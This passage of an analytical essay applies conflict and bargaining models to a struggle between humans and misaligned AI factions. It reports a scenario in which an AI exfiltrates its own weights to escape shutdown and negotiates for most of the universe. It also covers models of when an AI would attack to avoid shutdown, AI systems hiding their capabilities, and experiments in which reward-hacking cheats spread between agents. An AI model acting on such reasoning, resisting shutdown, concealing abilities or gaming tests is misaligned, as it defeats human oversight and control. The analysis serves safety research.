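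In an earlier model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, the stronger side always wins. Three rulers can coexist stably in that model if none is stronger than the other two combined, because the weaker partner in any alliance expects to be the next victim. Polborn and Polborn found that this stability is rare when chance also affects who wins. It then requires large differences in power between all three rulers and an intermediate level of decisiveness.

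Their model also shows how one side can force another into a war. Suppose the three have 20%, 35% and 45% of the power, and m = 4. The weakest ruler's prospects, calculated from their rules, are:

| What happens | Weakest ruler's expected share |
|---|---|
| Peace | 20% |
| It joins the middle ruler against the strongest | 6.7% |
| It stays out while the other two fight | 5.3% |
| It joins the strongest ruler against the middle one | 3.5% |

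The weakest ruler would refuse to plan an attack with the middle one. But if the middle ruler attacks anyway, the weakest does best to join in. The middle ruler can count on this, so attacking raises its expected share from 35% to 62%.

Real alliances are less fragile than these models imply, though they are not fully reliable. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) cites an early study in which only 27% of allies honoured their commitments. Later research, which checked what each treaty required, put the figure near 75%. In the laboratory, former allies fought each other harder over the spoils than strangers did, according to the Max Planck Society's release *Once the conflict is over* (2012).

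### Humans between two AI factions

Humans could become the weakest of three sides if most AI systems were misaligned but did not share a goal. In an example using Polborn and Polborn's rules with m = 2, two AI factions each have 45% of the power and humans have 10%.

| What happens | Humans' chance of final victory |
|---|---|
| The AI factions jointly attack humans first | 1.2% |
| All three fight separately | 2.4% |
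| Humans join one faction, then have to fight it | 2.8% |
| Humans wait and fight the winner | 4.7% |

Waiting is the humans' best option, but how well it works depends on how strong the first fight leaves the winner. If the winner lost half its strength, the humans' calculated chance would rise from 4.7% to 16.5%. If it instead captured all of its opponent's resources, their chance would fall to 1.2%.

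Humans' choice of ally could move either faction's chance of winning the first fight from 40% to 60%. That gives humans bargaining power, but they would need concessions in advance or an enforceable promise, since the winning ally would no longer need them.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more optimistic about several powerful AI systems. Their draft on what they call the polarity problem asks whether one superintelligence or many will shape the future, and which would be safer. They suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single dominant system would then probably be misaligned, while about a tenth of a large population would be on humanity's side. They add that humans might have influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

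A 10% chance of all the power and a guaranteed 10% share are worth the same on average, so this argument needs a reason to prefer the guaranteed share. Survival could be a reason, if a tenth of the power were enough to secure it, but that also depends on the other systems staying divided. For example, if one of ten equally strong systems is aligned, it wins a ten-way fight 10% of the time at any m. If the other nine unite against it, it wins 1.2% of the time at m = 2.

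Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge the danger of persistent wars in which humans would be civilian casualties. They tentatively prefer many systems, and they say readers who disagree can reverse their recommendations.

Most of the draft concerns whether several systems would survive at all. In its basic model, the first powerful AI tries to disable all possible rivals. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

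where the lag is how far the second AI's development is behind the first's. With average times of 60 for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defence, a single system is almost certain to prevail. With 15, 30 and 3, the probability is about 0.3%. (The draft gives these numbers without units.) The model assumes that the systems seek power, that an attack permanently disempowers anyone without a defence, and that a completed defence always works. Computing power matters only through its effect on these times, so the model cannot show how a lasting conflict between unequal sides would go.

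### A negotiated division of the universe

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a detailed story about such a conflict. It changes the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, by placing three American companies within a month of each other and assuming that alignment is slightly easier, the US government reacts more competently, and AI persuasion matters more.

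In the story, a misaligned American system called Agent-4 expects its developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. China's leading system, also misaligned, agrees to cooperate, and the two combine in what the scenario compares to a corporate merger. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither is ever able to.

Agent-4 later leaks its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept, even though the US offers computing power to those that refuse. Rivalry between states reduced the small faction's share in the common pool, but here it leads governments to host the faction.

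The two misaligned systems estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They then negotiate with Elara-3, an aligned American system, and get three quarters of the universe between them. Elara-3 accepts the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies because it is risk-averse and wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause.

This deal strongly favors the weaker side. If a war destroyed nothing and humans had a 90% chance of winning it, accepting would make sense only if they valued a guaranteed quarter of the universe at least 90% as much as the whole. People who care mainly about survival might value it that highly, and the destruction a real war would cause makes the deal more attractive. The concession therefore depends more on what humans want than on the misaligned systems' strength.

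The scenario's author thinks the deal could also plausibly break down, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic. He added that similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. Those exercises are some evidence of what informed players consider natural, but not of what AI systems would do.

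### Could AI systems trust each other more easily?

The scenario also contains the main argument against relying on divisions among AI systems. To enforce their bargain, its three AI systems design a new one, Consensus-1, which they can trust because they built it, and arrange for it to run on most of the world's AI chips. World leaders accept Consensus-1 without understanding what it will enforce, and they cannot get credible promises from the AI systems.

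If real AI systems could read each other's internal states, or jointly build a successor that both could check, they might solve the prisoner's dilemma in the truel. They could then divide the gains from removing humans even if they did not share a goal, and humans would be in the position of the weakest shooter when the two strongest have a pact.

AI systems may well be unable to do this. In the same scenario, Elara-3 and Agent-4 spend a week examining each other's memories and reasoning, and Agent-4 still makes the results ambiguous to human experts. Even the systems that design Consensus-1 are not entirely confident that it will honour their agreement, because aligning a new AI is hard for them too.

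In Chupilkin's attack game, which used current language models, attacks became more common when a third model joined. This does not suggest that restraint among three players comes easily either, although the models had no way to bind themselves to an agreement.

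## What a one-shot contest model leaves out

Most of the models so far describe a single contest between fixed sides, which choose their efforts at the same time and never negotiate. In a real conflict, each round would leave the sides richer or poorer for the next. They could also bargain, strike first, or win over each other's members. Adding some of these features to the models reverses the result for a small faction.

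### When winnings carry over

In a series of battles over one prize, winning a battle brings a side closer to the prize but does not make that side stronger. Suppose instead that two sides fight over the common pool repeatedly, and that each side's share of income in one round becomes its share of resources in the next. Suppose also that each side cares only about its income in the current round. The faction's share then changes as follows.

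| Round | m = 1, starting at 1% | m = 2, starting at 1% | m = 4, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12% | 3.2% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% | 1.1% |
| Long run | 50% | 50% | 0.4% |

The table and the other figures on carry-over are calculations from Hirshleifer's equations, not published results. At m = 1, a faction with 1% of the resources catches up in three rounds. At m = 2, it gains much less in one round but still catches up in seven rounds. A one-shot model with m = 2 makes the faction look like a minor problem because it stops after the first round, with the faction at 3%.

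At m = 4, a faction that starts with more than about 31% of the resources rises to half, and one that starts with less falls towards about 0.4%. It doesn't disappear, because at that point a short-sighted majority no longer finds it worthwhile to push it any lower.

A far-sighted majority would fight harder in the early rounds, because income it loses now also makes the faction stronger later. With the 1% faction, m = 1, and two rounds of 100 units of resources each, a majority maximizing its total income over both rounds spends about 20 units in the first instead of 9. This holds the faction's share of income to 4.7% instead of 10% in the first round, and to 21.6% instead of 31.6% in the second.

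When m = 1, a majority with foresight can slow the faction's growth but can't stop it without putting everything into fighting. This is because the share of a faction that puts everything into fighting is its resources divided by total fighting effort, which exceeds its previous share unless the majority does the same. At m = 2, the majority can hold the faction at 1% indefinitely by putting 10 units a round into fighting, compared with the 5.7 a short-sighted majority would choose. The extra effort lowers the majority's first-round income only slightly, from 90.5 units to 88.2, and prevents an even split six rounds later.

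### Whether a standoff can last

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked when rivals can keep fighting over resources without one of them taking over. He called this anarchy because no higher authority controls what the rivals take or how they defend it. He argued that anarchy is fragile, though not chaotic. It lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy, or to a formless state he called "amorphy", in which nobody holds on to resources for long. Examples of anarchy in the 2009 chapter version include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and elephant seals fighting over females.

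A simple calculation shows why m = 1 is a natural dividing line. Suppose two sides fight over the resources themselves and always put the same fraction of their resources into fighting. Each round then raises the odds between them to the power m, so the smaller side loses ground if m is above 1 and gains if it is below 1. At m = 2, a side that starts with 40% has 31% after one round, 16% after two and 4% after three. At m = 0.5, it has 45% after one round and 47% after two. In the common pool, the faction can keep gaining even at m = 2 because it puts a much larger fraction of its resources into fighting than the majority does.

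The minimum income matters too. If productivity does not grow and each round's output becomes the next round's resources, the majority in the m = 1 column goes from 99 units to 81, then 42, then 15. Since people need far more upkeep than a faction running on stolen servers, the majority could reach its minimum first, even though its income is larger.

Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, added free-riding, a collective action problem, to Hirshleifer's model and found that fighting and production can continue side by side even when decisiveness is well above 1. The balance becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises, but it does not suddenly collapse. An aligned majority whose members leave the fighting to each other might fail to eliminate a faction that a united majority could.

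Power can also build up as a stock. In Papazyan (2024), *Power Consolidation in Groups*, each generation inherits power, invests in adding to it and then competes for resources under the difference form. In the long run, everyone shares power equally, a few share it, or one holds it all. Only the last two outcomes are possible in large enough societies. A small faction would tend to lose power in this model because of the discouragement effect, whereas it catches up in the common pool at m = 1. Papazyan's players care only about their own generation, but he reports that his main results still hold if players look ahead, provided they are not extremely patient.

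### A tenth of output or a one-in-ten chance of losing everything

The two readings of p are equivalent only for a risk-neutral majority, and for humanity they are very different. An economy growing at 3% a year makes up a 10% loss of output in about four years, but nothing makes up for a permanent loss of control. If the majority faced a 10% chance of losing everything each year, it would more likely than not lose within seven years.

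The carry-over calculation therefore applies only if p is a share. If p is the chance of total victory, a faction with 1% of the resources either wins outright or is eliminated, rather than growing to 10% and then 32%.

A majority that dislikes risk also fights harder if it could lose everything. Suppose a single winner takes the common pool, and the majority's welfare rises with the square root of its income, so doubling its income raises its welfare by 41%. Against a 1% faction at m = 1, it spends 12.7 units instead of the 9 it would spend if it were risk-neutral, and its risk of losing everything falls from 10% to 7.3%. If doubling its income raised its welfare by only 7%, it would spend 26 units and face a risk of 3.6%. The second case is probably closer to how people would see a fight for survival, since being twice as rich is worth little compared with being alive.

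### Why the sides might settle

Fighting is usually a last resort, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas give three reasons why both sides may prefer to divide the prize peacefully. War is destructive. It is also risky, and people who dislike risk prefer a certain settlement. Finally, war can leave each side with the wrong mix of resources, for example if the winner gets all the land and the loser keeps most of the workers. No outside authority has to enforce the division, because each side's existing arms deter the other from breaking the deal.

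The terms can be surprisingly generous to the weaker side. Suppose that war would destroy 20% of output and that the sides agree to split equally whatever they save by avoiding it. This rule matches the standard solution for risk-neutral bargainers. For a faction with 1% of the resources and m = 1, it gives:

| | Faction's income | Majority's income |
|---|---|---|
| War | 7.2 | 64.8 |
| Settlement | 16.7 | 73.8 |

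The table is calculated from Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formulas. The faction gets about 18% of output, although it would win only 10% by fighting. The more destructive a war would be, the larger the faction's share, because each side can threaten the other with the whole loss. A faction that could do great damage might therefore do well in negotiations even if it had almost no chance of winning a war.

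The majority doesn't have to accept this rule. Both sides would also arm less under a rule that gave less weight to arms.

### Why they might fight anyway

Victory can end the need to arm, while a settlement leaves both sides in place and they have to arm again before the next one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas study two equal sides that contest the same resource in two periods, and assume that the loser of a war in the first period is eliminated. At m = 1, if both sides value the second period as much as the first, they prefer war when it would destroy less than 20% of the resource. This threshold falls to about 14% if they value the second period half as much as the first.

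A long future therefore makes war more attractive in this model. In other models it makes war less attractive, because each side can later punish the other for breaking an agreement, but a side that has been eliminated can't do this.

The argument assumes that victory is final. If the majority had to keep searching for hidden copies of the faction after winning, it would keep spending resources on defence and would gain much less from war. A faction that won completely might not need to keep defending itself, so it could have the stronger reason to fight.

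In his work on war, Fearon identified another difficulty, which arises when power changes over time. A side that is getting stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it could demand better ones, so its opponent may prefer to fight while it still can. If there is only one round, the deal mentioned earlier, with 10 units for a 1% faction and 90 for the majority, is better for both sides than fighting. But the deal lets the faction enter the next round with 10% of the resources. If the two sides then fight, almost all the benefit of the deal disappears, because the majority gets 136.8 units over both rounds, compared with 136.4 if it fights from the start and plans ahead (again calculated for m = 1). The majority would do better to offer something the faction cannot use for fighting, such as a promise to preserve the faction's systems.

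### Bargaining models for humans and AI

The legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein apply this reasoning to AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. In their basic model, humans and a misaligned AI each choose between attacking and leaving the other alone. Each gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack, although both would do better if neither did.

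Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property, so that both sides would lose profitable trade by fighting. Whether this works depends on what a successful attack is worth. If peace brings a side 3,000 in every period and a successful attack brings 5,000 once and nothing afterward, peace is worth more as long as the side values each period at more than 40% of the one before, a threshold calculated from their payoffs. If victory instead brings 5,000 in every period, attacking is worth more however patient the side is, because the victor no longer needs a trading partner. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems, which might need nothing from humans.

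*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns one unit of reward in each period until humans shut it down. It can accept a constant risk of shutdown, or give up a fixed amount of reward once to take control permanently. If the risk is 1% per period and the AI discounts the future by 1% per period, it attacks if that amount is less than about 49 periods' reward. If both rates are 10%, the limit is 3.7 periods' reward. Saklakov concludes that stable peace is impossible if the AI loses nothing by attacking, because humans who know this will try to shut it down first.

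Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds, whereas in a contest model it succeeds only with some probability. Suppose instead that an attack can fail, and that the only downside of attacking is that failure leads to shutdown. If the AI faces a 1% risk of shutdown in each period it waits and discounts the future by 1% per period, it would attack only if its chance of success were above 51%. A small faction would rarely have such a chance. But if the risk of shutdown rose to 10% per period, a chance of just over 9% would be enough. (Both thresholds are calculated from Saklakov's formulas.) Frequent shutdowns could therefore provoke a faction that would otherwise have waited, unless they also reduced its chance of success.

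Mohseni asks instead whether a peaceful bargain would leave humans better off than they were before AI. Suppose humans need 20% of all resources for this, and the same 20% would keep human workers and institutions running. An AI that does not care about humans gains from leaving them that much only if it would lose more than 20% of its output without them. Its capability makes no direct difference, because greater capability raises its output equally with and without human help.

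Humans also have leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail, but this leverage can shrink. Damage of 30 units is a serious threat to an AI that produces 100 but a minor one to an AI that produces 1,000. Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that AI systems will come to depend less on humans and that human threats will not keep pace with AI output. If both assumptions hold, only the AI's concern for humans can keep people as well off as before.

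Mohseni also finds a commitment problem during the transition. The AI cannot bind itself to a later agreement that could make both sides better off, so humans may halt AI development while they still can. If humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, capable systems would have reason to hide their abilities whether or not they are aligned, so concealment would not be evidence of misalignment.

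These three bargaining models take the consequences of a fight as given. A contest model could supply those consequences, and the bargaining models could explain whether a fight would happen.

### Who moves first

The models so far have mostly assumed that both sides choose their efforts at the same time. In his 1987 article *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, Avinash Dixit found that if one side can commit first and the other sees it, a favourite commits more effort than it otherwise would, and an underdog commits less.

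An underdog can benefit from moving first. The fixed prize at m = 1 is again an example, with a stake of 900 for the majority and 100 for the faction.

| | Both choose together | Faction commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Faction's effort | 9 | 2.8 |
| Majority's effort | 81 | 47.2 |
| Faction's chance | 10% | 5.6% |
| Faction's net gain | 1 | 2.8 |
| Majority's net gain | 729 | 803 |

(The table is calculated from the equations for the ratio form.) By visibly limiting its effort, the faction persuades the majority to put less into fighting, and both are better off. In the common pool, the order of moves makes no difference when the faction is small, because a small faction puts everything into fighting, whatever the majority does.

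Surprise works differently, because the majority does not see the first move and has only its peacetime defences. It is most dangerous when early gains last. Suppose a faction with one unit attacks a majority with two units in defence. At m = 1, the faction takes a third of the pool. If winnings carry over, that is enough for it to reach half in the next round, even against a fully prepared majority. At m = 4, the same attack takes only 5.9%, and the faction falls back to 4% in the next round. To keep growing, it would need to take more than 31%, which would require catching the majority with less than about 1.2 units in defence.

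### When attack and defence both grow

When both sides' efforts grow tenfold, the ratio form gives the same result, while the difference form with a fixed k favours the stronger side more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that growth in both sides' investment may instead help the attacker at first and the defender later, with the search for software flaws as one example.

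To see how this can happen, suppose that the majority's software contains 100 flaws and that each side finds each flaw independently, with a probability that rises with its effort. The majority fixes every flaw it finds, and the faction gets in if it finds at least one that the majority has missed. The majority always puts in 19 times as much effort as the faction.

| Effort on both sides, relative to the start | Chance that the faction finds a given flaw | Chance that the majority finds it | Chance that the faction gets in |
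|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 9% |
| 10 | 1% | 17% | 56% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 61% | 85% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 85% | 76% |
| 200 | 18% | 98% | 33% |
| 500 | 39% | 99.99% | 0.3% |

The faction has 5% of the total effort throughout. When neither side searches much, the faction usually has nothing to exploit, and its chance of getting in is 9%. More searching raises that chance to 85%, because the faction needs only one flaw and the majority still misses many. With still more searching, the majority finds almost everything, and the faction's chance falls almost to zero.

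The calculation assumes that nobody writes new software. If developers keep adding flaws, or users are slow to install fixes, the last stage may never arrive. The calculation also suggests that a majority with plenty of AI systems should search its own software before a conflict begins, so that it reaches the later rows of the table before the faction starts searching.

### Systems that change sides

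A contest model assigns every unit of resources to one side from the start. AI systems could move between the sides in ways that soldiers and factories usually cannot. A faction could steal a model's weights, and the majority would still have its own copy. The theft would add to the faction's skill but not to its computing power, because the faction would still need chips to run the model.

A faction would gain more by winning over systems that already run on the majority's chips, because it would get the chips too. In the common pool at m = 1, a faction with 1% of the resources raises its share of income from 10% to 20% if it wins over another 3% of the resources. The majority might also recover some of the faction's systems by retraining them.

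There may be no separate faction. In Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, each firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between the owner's work and an unauthorised task, such as getting a high test score without doing the job properly. Diverting capacity reduces the firm's profits, which the agent also values, so market prices limit diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms, which makes the owner's work less rewarding. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. In this model, r results from many agents' choices and can change without a battle.

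Misbehaviour can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade this. Of the agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

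Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. If loyalty to a faction spread like this, r could grow quickly even if no servers changed hands.

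The experiments, however, measured cheating on coding tasks rather than loyalty to a faction. The agents were copying a method that worked, and nothing suggests that they shared a longer-term goal. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Agents committed to a shared cause would probably have kept cheating, but when the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

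Resistance also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. A majority that ran several models and let them warn each other might therefore lose fewer systems to a faction than one that relied on copies of a single model.
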